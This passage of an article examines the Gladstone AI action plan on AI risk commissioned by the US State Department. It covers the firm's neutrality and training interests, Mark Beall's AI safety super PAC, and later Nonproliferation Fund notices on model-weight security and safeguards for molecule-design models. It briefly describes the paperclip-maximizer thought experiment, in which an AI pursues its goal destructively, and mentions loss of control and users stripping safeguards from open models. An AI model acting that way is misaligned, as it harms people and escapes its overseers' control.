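Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that national security agencies routinely commission such reports when they lack the capacity to understand a fast-moving technology themselves. He said the Department had asked Gladstone to be "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". There were several reasons to doubt that Gladstone was neutral.

Gladstone had briefed the Bureau before the competition, so it may have helped form the officials' idea of the problem, which every other applicant would then have had to respond to. The Department could answer that anyone eligible was free to compete, and the copy of the notice on the grants site Granted AI calls it an "open competition". That is a fair reply to a charge that officials simply handed the firm the money, but a weaker reply to the worry that Gladstone had influenced their thinking.

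The firm also had a commercial interest in what it recommended. HigherGov lists computer training as the main business of Gladstone's Delaware company. One of the plan's sixteen actions is for the government to prepare for AI emergencies through education and training, and TIME reported that parts of the full document call for heavy spending on teaching officials how AI works. In the executive summary, Harris and colleagues recommend the training without mentioning that their company provides it.

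On conflicts of interest, Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and was not affiliated with any organization that had a vested interest in the outcome. His answer covers investors, donors and AI labs, and the critics VentureBeat quoted offered no evidence against it. But it doesn't address Gladstone's own interest in the government buying more training.

This interest probably did not drive the plan. Training is a small part of the plan, and the main proposals, such as licensing and limits on computing power, would have brought the firm no obvious income. People who know a new technology well enough to assess it tend to make their living from that knowledge, so the Department would have struggled to find an expert with nothing to gain. Still, a firm that sells briefings on AI risk gains when officials worry about it, whichever recommendations they accept.

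Gladstone has continued to find government customers. In June 2025 the Air Force gave it a three-year contract worth up to $5 million, according to Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. The Air Force had received no other offers, and had committed $570,000 of this, more than twice the maximum for the State Department study. Federal Compass classifies most of the firm's Air Force work as education and training. The contract is for using AI in flight tests, and nothing in the entry connects it to the State Department's study, though the report may have helped Gladstone's reputation with such buyers.

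### Beall's super PAC

Mark Beall was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024. On 11 March, the day the plan became public, he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). Beall told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, it was the first super PAC for AI safety. He founded it with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, but described the group as bipartisan.

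The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and get a law passed by the end of the year. It hoped to raise millions of dollars but did not disclose its funding commitments. VentureBeat asked Beall whether he would seek money from well-known AI scientists or from organizations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophes. He answered that he wanted as big a coalition as possible.

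The VentureBeat reporter found it strange that a campaign group had launched on the same day as an apparently nonpolitical report. Jeremie Harris replied that Beall ran the PAC entirely independently and that Gladstone had no part in decisions about the timing. This may well be true, but Beall, as a co-author, probably knew roughly when the plan would come out and could have chosen the date himself to benefit from the publicity. He also linked the two efforts, saying that Gladstone had done "a great service with its academic paper" but "now, the real work begins". He wanted Congress to pass a first law on AI, and the plan had also asked Congress for legislation.

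The overlap makes it harder to present the plan as neutral analysis, since one of its three authors was campaigning for a similar goal two weeks after Gladstone delivered it. But the overlap is poor evidence that the PAC distorted the findings. Someone who concludes that a danger is urgent has a good reason to go into politics. The authors had also submitted the survey, which contains their main conclusions about the risks, in November 2023, while Beall was still running the firm. The launch does show how strongly he felt. He had already written on X that the country urgently needed safeguards "before we get an AI 9/11".

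### Edouard Harris's earlier views

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had written about the "paperclip maximizer" on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up turning everything within reach into them. VentureBeat reported that Harris called it "a very deep and interesting question" and that many people consider the scenario far-out.

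A person can find a thought experiment interesting without expecting it to happen. This one illustrates outer alignment failure, which the Department had in effect asked about when it included misalignment in its request. Having thought about it was therefore arguably a qualification. But the comment casts some doubt on Harris's claim that his team had no preconceptions. The brothers' own account is stronger evidence against that claim, because they say GPT-3 alarmed them in 2020 and they left their company over it. Gladstone may have been financially independent of every other party with a stake in the answer, but it had a stake of its own, and its founders had held a view on the main question for more than two years before the Department asked it.

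Some of the critics also had interests. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, an open-source AI platform, mocked the idea that open-source AI would cause human extinction and said closed-source AI was more likely to. He attributed the idea to TIME's article. However, Harris and colleagues had listed both closed-source development of frontier models and open release as sources of catastrophic risk in the survey.

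### The Fund's later work on AI

TIME asked whether the Bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors, but got no answer. The Fund's later spending plans show which AI risks officials wanted to work on, but not whether the Bureau made that change, because an office can pay for projects on a subject without formally adding it to a list.

On 1 April 2024, five weeks after Gladstone delivered the plan, the State Department posted the Fund's $2 million notice on the security of AI developers. The recipient would bring together AI developers, security experts and US officials to work out how to prevent the theft and leakage of AI systems, then test the resulting measures at an AI developer outside the United States. The State Department gave examples of suitable protections, including programs to detect insider threats and checks on who a developer's customers are.

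This is the closest match to Gladstone's work. The survey had warned that the leading labs largely lacked the security to stop states from stealing their models, and both documents use the word "exfiltration" for such theft. But Gladstone was mainly worried about theft from American companies, which could not have hosted the pilot. The Fund described its mission as partly foreign assistance, which would explain why it wanted to spend the money on a developer abroad.

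Misalignment was no longer a priority. When a prospective applicant asked whether the Fund wanted work on guardrails and alignment or on traditional cybersecurity, the Fund said in written answers, published under the initials NDF, that it was primarily seeking traditional cybersecurity and would consider other approaches only as a supplement. Eighteen months earlier, the Department had specifically asked for an assessment that included misalignment. Gladstone had responded by recommending that the government fund alignment research, including methods that would still work on AGI.

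In late 2024 the Fund turned to AI models that chemists and biologists use to design molecules. Officials were worried because researchers had shown in academic journals that models for finding new drugs could also find chemicals as potent as nerve agents. The State Department offered $4 million for projects to test such models for weaknesses, develop safeguards and write international guidelines, with applications due on 12 November. It also invited proposals for using AI to detect illicit weapons work. Gladstone had listed weaponized biology and materials science among the risks of AI, but it had concentrated on general-purpose systems from frontier labs, while the Fund was now looking mostly at specialist scientific tools.

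The Department offered the same amount again on 21 May 2026, after the Fund had moved to the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, and relisted the notice on 29 June. Much of the text was unchanged. In 2024, officials had told applicants to build on AI principles agreed by the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2026, the Department instead told them that their results should protect national security. It also asked for safeguards that would hold up in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without greatly reducing the models' other abilities.

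Gladstone had reached a different conclusion about open models. Edouard Harris told TIME that an openly released model could turn out to be dangerous later "even if it looks safe", and that nobody can undo the release. Users with access to a model's weights could remove its safeguards easily and cheaply, so in its plan Gladstone urged officials to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights. In its 2026 notice, the Fund instead invited proposals for safeguards that would still work after a model's weights were published.

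### Did the report influence these notices?

No document establishes a link. Gladstone and its report do not appear in the background or aims of any of the three notices. The sources officials cite are academic journals, the G7 and OECD principles and, in 2026, an administration memo on research priorities. The Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* (U.S. Department of State, 2026) covers only who could apply.

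The timing allows for some influence on the April 2024 notice. The Fund says it negotiates and coordinates its projects thoroughly across the government, so five weeks would have been a short time to turn the action plan into a new competition. The survey is a more plausible source because the Department had received it five months earlier, and officials involved in the project may have seen drafts before that.

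But officials could have got the same concerns elsewhere. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the weights from theft. That same month, the International Security Advisory Board had warned the Department that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, a warning at least as close to the later notices as anything Gladstone wrote. The Fund also offered no money specifically for loss of control or the dangers of AGI, two of the more distinctive parts of Gladstone's work, which weakens the case that Gladstone influenced it.

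It is also unclear whether the Fund made any awards under these notices. It planned one award or several smaller ones in April 2024, up to three later that year, and two to five in 2026. The Fund may have repeated the competition in 2026 because the earlier one produced nothing worth funding, or because it went well enough to run again. Applications for the latest round closed on 21 July 2026. If the Fund kept to its April 2024 timetable for choosing recipients, any projects would barely have begun by the end of 2026.
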